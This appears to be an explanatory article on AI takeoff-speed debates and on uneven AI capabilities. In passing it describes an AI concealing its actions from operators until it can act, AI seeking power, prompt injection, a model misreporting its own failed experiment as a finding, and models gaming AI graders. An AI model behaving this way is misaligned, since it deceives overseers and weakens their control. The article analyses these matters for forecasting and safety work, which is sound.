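# Gradual and uneven growth of AI capabilities, and what it means for safety planning

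## How does gradual AI growth differ from an intelligence explosion?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being one useful technology among others to far exceeding human ability overall. Researchers have argued for decades about how it will go. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, each gain speeds up the next, and capability grows very fast. Others expect a gradual takeoff that spreads over years, with weaker systems visibly changing the world before stronger ones arrive.

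The best-known defenders of the gradual view also think that growth will eventually become explosive, but they disagree with their opponents about what happens before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks a gradual one more likely. A gradual takeoff would let people see the danger coming and test their safety methods on AI that is still below human level, whereas a sudden one would require those methods to be ready before anyone had a chance to try them. The drawback of a gradual takeoff is that many governments and companies would shape the result, and nobody would really be in charge of it.

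### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that Alan Turing thought as early as 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

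Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can. Those machines design even better ones, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good wanted it built soon, and the abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

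Good gave no timetable for the explosion. His argument also starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so it doesn't describe the years before that machine. Most of the later debate has been about those two gaps.

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for the explosion.) Hanson asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company with a set of tools that can improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process many times, and then suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse,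 hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key insights, but that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate slowly across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson did not deny that such loops can matter, but counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that were big and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially. Hanson also thought that leaders in such a burst now find it harder to leave everyone else behind, because information leaks and competitors share standards. Farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions did.

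Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better tools did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would close that loop. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of just collecting it, and argues that such a process should either peter out or explode. It would proceed at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky considered unlikely. One reader objected that the formula for compound interest has no such gap between slow and fast, since the interest rate can take any value. That seems right about the formula. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that the speeds people could follow make up only a small part of the possible range, and it is hard to say how anyone could have checked that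 in 2008.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the possibilities as a spectrum from a "fizzle", in which ever more effort produces ever smaller gains, to an intelligence explosion. Between them he placed "combustion", a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, in which AI does a small but growing part of the world's mental work and economic growth rises smoothly along with it. Even this middle case could involve very fast growth. Hanson forecast that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year.

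The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms slow, moderate and fast takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. Many people would now call a takeoff of three or four years slow, but it is only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

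### Four questions that people run together

Bostrom's scale classifies takeoffs only by how long they take. Arguments about takeoff usually involve at least three other questions, which have to be answered separately: whether progress comes in jumps, whether progress speeds up further progress, and whether all abilities improve together.

The length of a takeoff depends on where you start and stop measuring. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, but neither point is sharply defined. Tom Davidson's economic model of takeoff starts with AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and stops at AI that can do all of them. In the model, this takes about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

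Growth can be very fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. For this reason, the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, treats speed and continuity as separate properties. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's result to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away.

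Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a better-measured case from nuclear physics. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At each step the neutron level rose and then flattened out. After one more pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Each neutron was now producing an average of 1.0006 new ones, up from slightly less than one. The growth was that slow only because a small share of neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Neither curve contains a jump, but a team could manage the first and could hardly have reacted to the second. Yudkowsky adds that uranium is not intelligent and that the example proves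 nothing about AI, but it does show that continuous growth is not always slow enough to manage.

Smooth progress can also feel sudden because people care about some levels of ability far more than others. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, also in a single year and at the same rate, it transforms society.

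The third question concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Recursive self-improvement and a sudden jump in capabilities can each happen without the other. The world economy has always used its discoveries to make further discoveries, and for many decades it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, broke the trend in computer Go with little that was technically new and without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky uses that example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their long online discussion.

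Good's argument also assumed a machine that overtakes people at everything at once, but real systems have not developed that way. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for an AI's being far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. In 2021, Yudkowsky noticed something similar in the game-playing system MuZero and the text generator GPT-3. Each outdid a chimpanzee across a wide range of problems, but Yudkowsky judged that neither was as smart as a chimpanzee. Jaggedness makes a takeoff harder to date, because an AI passes human ability at different times for different tasks. It can also slow Good's loop, because if AI is superb at most of the work of designing AI but poor at one essential part, people still have to do that part at human speed.

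### Christiano's test

Christiano took over the gradual side of the debate with a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". It argues that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make. That slightly worse version should still come close to transforming the world, so the large effects should begin before the strongest systems exist. Most technologies have developed this way, including ships, computers and chess programs.

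Christiano made the disagreement testable by turning it into a prediction about gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

At a constant yearly growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That gives the following scale:

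| Yearly growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The first row roughly matches the world economy's recent growth. A takeoff counts as slow only if growth averages 19% a year, more than six times the ordinary rate, for about four years before it reaches 100%. Both the "slow" and fast paths therefore end with an economy that doubles within a year and is still accelerating.

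For example, if output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successive years, it multiplies by 2.4, so the takeoff counts as slow even if output doubles in the fifth year. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 30% in the fourth, it rises by only 42% in total. The takeoff then counts as fast if output doubles in the fifth year, even though growth passed through an intermediate stage. The test measures how long the world spends in that intermediate stage and does not directly test for technical breakthroughs.

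The word "slow" has caused much confusion because Christiano used it for gradual growth, which he argued would change the world more, and sooner, than an intelligence explosion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term's continued use seven years later and proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Yudkowsky also objected to the claim that gradual growth brings effects sooner, because it assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, whereas people who expect gradual growth usually expect superintelligence later.

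Christiano favored the gradual view, but when Astral Codex Ten wrote up the debate, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The test applied to history

The research group AI Impacts checked whether economic growth has always sped up in Christiano's gradual manner, using estimates of gross world product that reach back far beyond 10,000 BC. For each date, its researchers calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

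They found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. This second case coincides with the start of farming, around 9000 BC. The 300 years after 1300 AD were nearly a third exception. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before then, but it had doubled over a 1,200-year period that ended slightly earlier, before the economy shrank.

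By this test, the Industrial Revolution, the largest well-documented economic acceleration, was a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would still have a precedent, since the arrival of farming seems to have been fast.

These findings are tentative. Figures for world output in 10,000 BC are educated guesses, and AI Impacts had to extrapolate to rule out an earlier doubling. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. History also offers only a handful of transitions on this scale, so two exceptions are a large share of the cases.

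*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* raises a more basic doubt about whether past growth is good evidence for a coming explosion. Some economic models fit all of history with a single curve on which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Extended forward, the curve predicts an explosion, with AI as its next stage. But these models may no longer predict this when their key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and they probably overstate how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. These problems undercut any forecast of an explosion based on the curve, including a gradual one. The case for either kind of takeoff then has to rest on what AI itself can do.

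### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then discussed it with him. Yudkowsky accepted the test as a bet and took the other side. Christiano had pictured a fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected measured growth to stay at about 5% until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, more or less at once.

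This stems from a disagreement about precursors. Yudkowsky grants that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denies that the predecessor must have had nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful airplane, but none that flew 80% slower. Bitcoin had no forerunner a year earlier with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Yudkowsky thinks that ideas and technology may well accumulate smoothly while the ability to do a particular thing does not, and that the effect on the world depends on that ability.

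Regulation and concealment could also keep the effects of moderately capable AI out of economic statistics. Self-driving cars add nothing to output until governments allow them on the road. If AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients still get it no sooner, because approval and manufacturing take up nearly all the time. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but it may act once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behavior, after a period that looked unusually quiet.

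Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can unlock ability across a huge range of tasks at once. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, and so left easy improvements in toolmaking or science untouched for millions of years. In his view, AI companies do aim at usefulness, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, somebody will make it early, and large untapped gains should not accumulate.

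Yudkowsky conceded that this might change the shape of the curve, but not that it would make the curve smooth. He argued that evolution got from chimpanzee to human without passing through a creature that was 95% as general as humans and had 10% of their impact, so such a leap is possible and AI research could run into one too. Astral Codex Ten concluded from the exchange that the example deserves little weight either way. Christiano's reply does seem to remove most of the example's value as a forecast, since it explains why chimpanzees stayed so unproductive without assuming anything strange about intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a leap.

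Christiano applied the same argument to self-improvement. Before there is AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already have sped up research somewhat. In this picture, AI progress still feeds back into itself and growth is eventually explosive, but the acceleration starts early and builds. Yudkowsky thought instead that a company might use its AI on a dozen minor internal projects, then one day have it improve its own design and end up with a much more general system.

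### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Some critics of the test think a gradual takeoff is quite possible but object to measuring it by economic output. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, made this case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that planning should focus on the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Nobody has shown that the AI capabilities that bring about this point are the same ones that raise economic growth, or that both effects follow after the same delay, so the point of no return could come years before or after growth rises. Kokotajlo thought it would more likely come before, because a new technology takes years to spread through an economy, while an AI that wanted power would only have to neutralize its opponents.

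Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was already too late for much of the rest of the world to prevent European dominance. World output took off only later, with industrialization, and accelerated sharply around 1850. Commenters disputed the dates, pointing out that growth had already been rising by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the case gave less support than it had seemed to, but the logical point about the two delays does not depend on it.

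Instead of measuring output, Kokotajlo would ask whether the period before the point of no return includes warning shots, which are harmful but limited incidents that reveal a larger danger in time to respond. He would also ask whether, during that period, the people in charge understand the risk and power is spread among many actors. These things are harder to measure than a growth rate, but they are closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a takeoff will be gradual.

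Another problem is that even perfectly steady technical progress can fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, so that its output adds to theirs. Human output grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts very small and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output has roughly caught up with human output. By then the total is about 2.2 times what it was four years earlier, so at these growth rates the takeoff counts as slow.

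If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, just as steadily, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only about 12% as much as people do. Total output is then only about a quarter higher than it was four years before, so the takeoff counts as fast. A chart of AI output alone would have shown a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years, while the statistics for the whole economy would have shown little change until growth suddenly surged.

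In real economies, AI often complements human work, so it raises the value of that work long before it can replace it. This spreads the effect over more years. Regulation and slow adoption do the opposite by keeping early gains out of the figures. The result of the test therefore depends as much on institutions, and on how well AI and people complement each other, as on the technology.

### Cotra's yardstick

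In February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a longtime analyst of AI timelines, proposed a different measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra 2026), based on progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and industrial chemistry. One year of progress is what human scientists and engineers achieve in twelve months at their average pace over roughly the past 20 years. Cotra supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress these fields will make in each calendar year after that.

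On the intelligence explosion view, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone make it vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technology that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this feedback loop cannot start in earnest until machines do the physical work behind AI as well as the research. That takes longer, and signs of it appear in the physical world before science is fully automated. Cotra stresses that even then, only years would pass between automated science and a world that people today would not recognize.

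The third view is that there will be no takeoff. On this view, AI that automates research will make technology advance somewhat faster, or merely keep it from stagnating. Some who hold it expect AI to sustain 2% annual economic growth a little longer, or to add half a percentage point. Cotra suspects that most skeptics about catastrophic risk belong here, including many who believe human-level AI is only a few years away. If so, timelines are no longer a reliable sign of disagreement, because two people can predict human-level AI in the same year and mean entirely different things by it.

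The disagreement matters for both military competition and decisions about slowing AI down. Suppose one country is six months ahead in AI. If six months of AI progress equal centuries of weapons research, that country probably has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. If they equal eight months of weapons research, it has an ordinary military edge. Slowing AI down by a year or two helps a great deal if it lets people get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200, but not much if technology is advancing at its usual speed.

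Cotra's three views use the same date for automated science so that they are easier to compare. In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, which comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably expect that date to come later too. Cotra adds in another note that, under the fast view, AI's cognitive abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would stay nearly flat until shortly before the end. Cotra prefers to graph physical technology because it shows how a takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies. That graph would give them very little warning if the fast view turned out to be correct.

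## Why is AI ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others?

In 2024 the best models answered about half the questions correctly on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions that a web search doesn't help with, but the same models had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Helen Toner, the head of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave this example of jaggedness in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*.

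### Measuring unevenness against people

The definition of jaggedness compares tasks that people find about equally hard, so a jagged profile reflects human abilities as much as the machine's. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner argued that people assume whatever is hard for them is hard in general, when that difficulty is a product of human evolution. Seeing whether lines cross feels easy to us because our ancestors needed good eyesight, but nothing comparable prepared them for graduate physics.

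*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. Because people have uneven skills too, the paper compares a model with a whole population. It counts the model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match people's, or if it is better than people by the same margin at everything.

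For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They then cap *z*, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these capped values across all *N* tasks:

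*J* = √( Σ(*z* − average *z*)² / *N* )

Their worked example uses two tasks: a mathematics competition called AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved at both tasks but gained more on the puzzles, so its performance was more even across the two than the older model's. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to show a trend. The human comparison groups also differ, since people who enter mathematics competitions are already good at mathematics.

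The cap also makes it hard to tell from the index whether jaggedness is going away. If a model scores 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 above on the puzzles, its index is 1. If its mathematics score then rises to 30 standard deviations above people, the index is still 1. A model that is beyond the cap on every task gets an index of zero, however uneven it is. The index is therefore useful for finding where AI still lags behind people, but it can't show how far ahead AI has moved on its strongest tasks.

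### The consultants experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that researchers ran with the Boston Consulting Group in 2023, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 758 of the firm's consultants did realistic work with no AI, with GPT-4 (then the strongest model available), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

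About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders scored their answers at about 5.8 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. The weaker half of the consultants gained more than the stronger half.

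The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interviews with details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had also received the introduction.

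AI also made the wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the correct solution rated the AI-assisted recommendations 18% to 25% higher for coherence and persuasiveness, and the improvement held even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it was argued would have been misled.

The researchers had designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it, and revised it over several rounds of testing until it did. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how common such tasks were, even in 2023. It shows that skilled professionals doing familiar work could not tell where the AI's competence ended. The size of the gain on the shoe task also depends on who is judging. When product design students with footwear experience rated the creativity of the shoe ideas, AI raised the scores by 12% to 14%, less than half the improvement in the original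 grades.

### The profile in late 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, and AI is now far better at the tasks it does best. It has solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize and asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions news of a proof made with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

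*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physics specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs but had no human help, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three other models solved between 21 and 34. No model solved the problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it.

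These calculations apply known methods to new cases, so they do not test whether an AI can pick a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current systems are poor at this. When asked for new problems, the systems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull, and when a problem proves too hard, they rarely switch to a simpler one that is just as interesting. The researchers say that they cannot quantify this and that others may have had different experiences. They also wrote in October that AI working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the field by mid-November.

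AI models still fall short at some ordinary office work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. It graded the results by the standards it sets for employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two best-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra had outdone physicists at their own calculations, but when it ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

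Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

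A high score on one test and a low score on another don't establish jaggedness, because one test may be harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduce a benchmark of eleven professional fields, on which the best model scores 12%. Without human scores for comparison, we can tell little from these scores about where AI is ahead of people. The physics and Epoch results are more informative because they can be compared with human work. Specialists had solved the physics problems, and Epoch's staff do the office tasks as part of their jobs.

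In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a business professor who helped run the consultants experiment, calls the latest models "Jagged AGI". He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched and built a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was extremely dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but did not catch any of them on its own. Mollick concludes that the remaining gaps are mostly in taste and judgment, which makes them harder to describe than the plain errors of earlier models. He also admits that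 it is sometimes hard to tell whether the AI has such a gap or he failed to say what he wanted.

### Where the gaps come from

#### Some results are cheap to check

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt as right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Developers can run this cycle many times without anyone reading the answers, as long as the marking takes little compute and is hard to fool. Researchers call a task verifiable if its results can be marked this way, as with a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass a set of tests.

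Business strategy has no such marking program. It may take years to find out whether a plan was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Toner also mentions arranging summer camps for several children, which involves comparing dates, reading reviews, and finding out where their friends are going. The task isn't intellectually demanding, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the result.

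When no exact check exists, developers can use a second AI to grade a model's answers, but the model then learns whatever that grader rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Training with AI graders would explain this combination, though one reviewer's impressions can't establish the cause.

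The fact that some tasks are easier to check than others also distorts the evidence about AI's abilities. A task that a program can check is easy to train on and easy to turn into a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the kind of work that AI is best at, and a rising average score may be weak evidence of its ability at other work. Chandra and colleagues, for instance, needed problems with definite answers, and found these easier to come by in quantum field theory than in some other areas of physics.

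#### Some contexts are hard to write down

An AI model can only use the information it receives. Software is the ideal case because a program is already text, and a developer can give the model all of it. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown. The job involves several clumsy internal websites and partly outdated guidance documents. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers a call or an e-mail. Most of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and a system built around it would probably be useless at another university.

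Giving a model more context does not always help. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the result was too crowded to communicate its point. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

#### Some settings contain adversaries

When a scientist uses AI to analyze data, everyone in the laboratory wants it to succeed. But a company that lets AI read e-mails from strangers exposes it to attackers, who can hide instructions in a message or web page so that the model follows them instead of its owner's, a technique called prompt injection. Toner sees this as one reason companies have been slow to let AI agents act on their own. In military work, the adversary may be a state with a strong incentive to make the system fail.

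Attackers can make a model's rare mistakes frequent. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a scientist using it may never notice, but an attacker can search for that input and use it every time. A trick that works on a model also usually works on every copy of it, whereas a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. A model can therefore be reliable enough for a laboratory but not for a bank, even if its average accuracy is the same in both.

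#### Some work is physical

Many predictions about human-level AI cover only mental work, often defined as anything a person could do remotely. Toner points out that such a forecast already predicts very uneven abilities, and that the boundary of remote work is less clear than it looks. For example, an event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking through the venue.

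Laboratory science falls on both sides of that boundary. In some areas of materials research, robots can already mix a compound and measure its properties automatically, so an AI can run the whole cycle. Toner's husband, a chemist, instead builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite fit, works out why, and builds another. A senior colleague could advise him over a video call, which would count as remote work. But the advice is good because the colleague has spent decades handling such equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience doing as well.

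#### Training data covers some subjects better than others

Models learn first from huge amounts of text, so they know most about subjects that people have written about in detail. Chandra and colleagues ran every model on the physics test a second time with web search switched off. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, even though many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers that a person would have to look up. The researchers conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. There is no comparable literature on how to get a grant exception approved at Georgetown, or on how a well-made part feels.

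These explanations are hard to tell apart because the same jobs tend to score well or badly on all of them. For example, programming is easy to check, consists of text, is well documented and requires no physical work, while managing grants is hard to check, depends on unwritten knowledge and leaves little public record. Differences between rival models suggest that developers' choices also matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but it more likely comes from how the two companies trained their models than from any general limit of AI.

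### Whether the gaps will last

Toner argues that AI may stay jagged even while it keeps improving. This leaves open that AI will eventually beat people at most or all things, and that it could cause severe disruption in the near future. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but a long period of turbulence comes first, and anyone living through a transition has to deal with that turbulence. Toner therefore wants more attention to the order in which AI gains abilities and the time between them.

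Many AI forecasters expect the gaps to close. Some think companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can replace a remote employee without the company changing how it works. Toner's clearest example is a chart by the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner that puts all abilities on a single scale. It rates GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher.

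The strongest reason to expect AI's abilities to become more even is that AI may soon do AI research itself. This research is largely programming and running experiments, which models are already very good at. Once they can do all of it, a company could direct any number of them at whatever AI still does badly. On this view, they could fix current weaknesses by inventing better ways to grade open-ended work, collecting the missing data and training models to resist attacks.

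More research could plausibly remove some causes of this unevenness, but others seem harder to remove this way. Better graders and resistance to attacks are research problems, so more research should help. But to learn an organization's unwritten knowledge, an AI needs someone to give it access and time to learn how the place works. Physical skill needs robots, which take time to build and test. Research also depends on feedback, so even a very capable automated researcher can't make an AI better at strategy unless it can tell good strategy from bad.

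The argument also assumes that AI research includes no tasks that AI does badly enough to keep people in Good's loop. Choosing promising experiments could be one such task. Toner told ChinaTalk that lasting jaggedness would make a fast takeoff less likely for this sort of reason, but she was not certain that it would last. The two sides therefore disagree about whether automated research would close the gaps in AI's abilities before those gaps could hold it up.

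Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that people will stay ahead of AI in scientific judgment for long. People's talent for science, including taste and a sense of which directions are promising, presumably came from abilities that evolution favored. Evolution also favored recognizing faces, using language and guessing what others are thinking, and AI has steadily caught up with people at those. Coey sees no reason why science should be an exception, and suggests that AI might match Einstein's work of 1905 while the best human software salespeople still outsell it. The argument is useful against the idea that machines can't have taste, but it includes no estimate of how long AI would take to catch up.

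Several gaps have closed quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a standard deviation below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test of AI on staff work because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

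The puzzles and the game, however, have clear right answers or a clear winner. Toner's account also predicts progress on such tasks, so that progress is weak evidence that gaps on tasks that are harder to check will close as fast. Epoch's office tasks are a better test, and the results are mixed. The score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, while that of OpenAI's stayed at 65%, if the two rounds of grading are comparable. Mowshowitz thought models had stopped misreading what users want, until the problem returned with GPT-6.2 Astra.

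Coey wrote in May 2026 that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was growing, because the best kept improving while every model still made basic mistakes somewhere. Even if the worst performance is now improving too, AI could stay very uneven after it has passed people at everything. By the time its weakest skill matches a person's, its average will be far beyond human level, which is why Coey regards the weakest skill as a lagging indicator of what AI can do. A forecaster who waits for that skill to reach human level before taking AI seriously will be very late.

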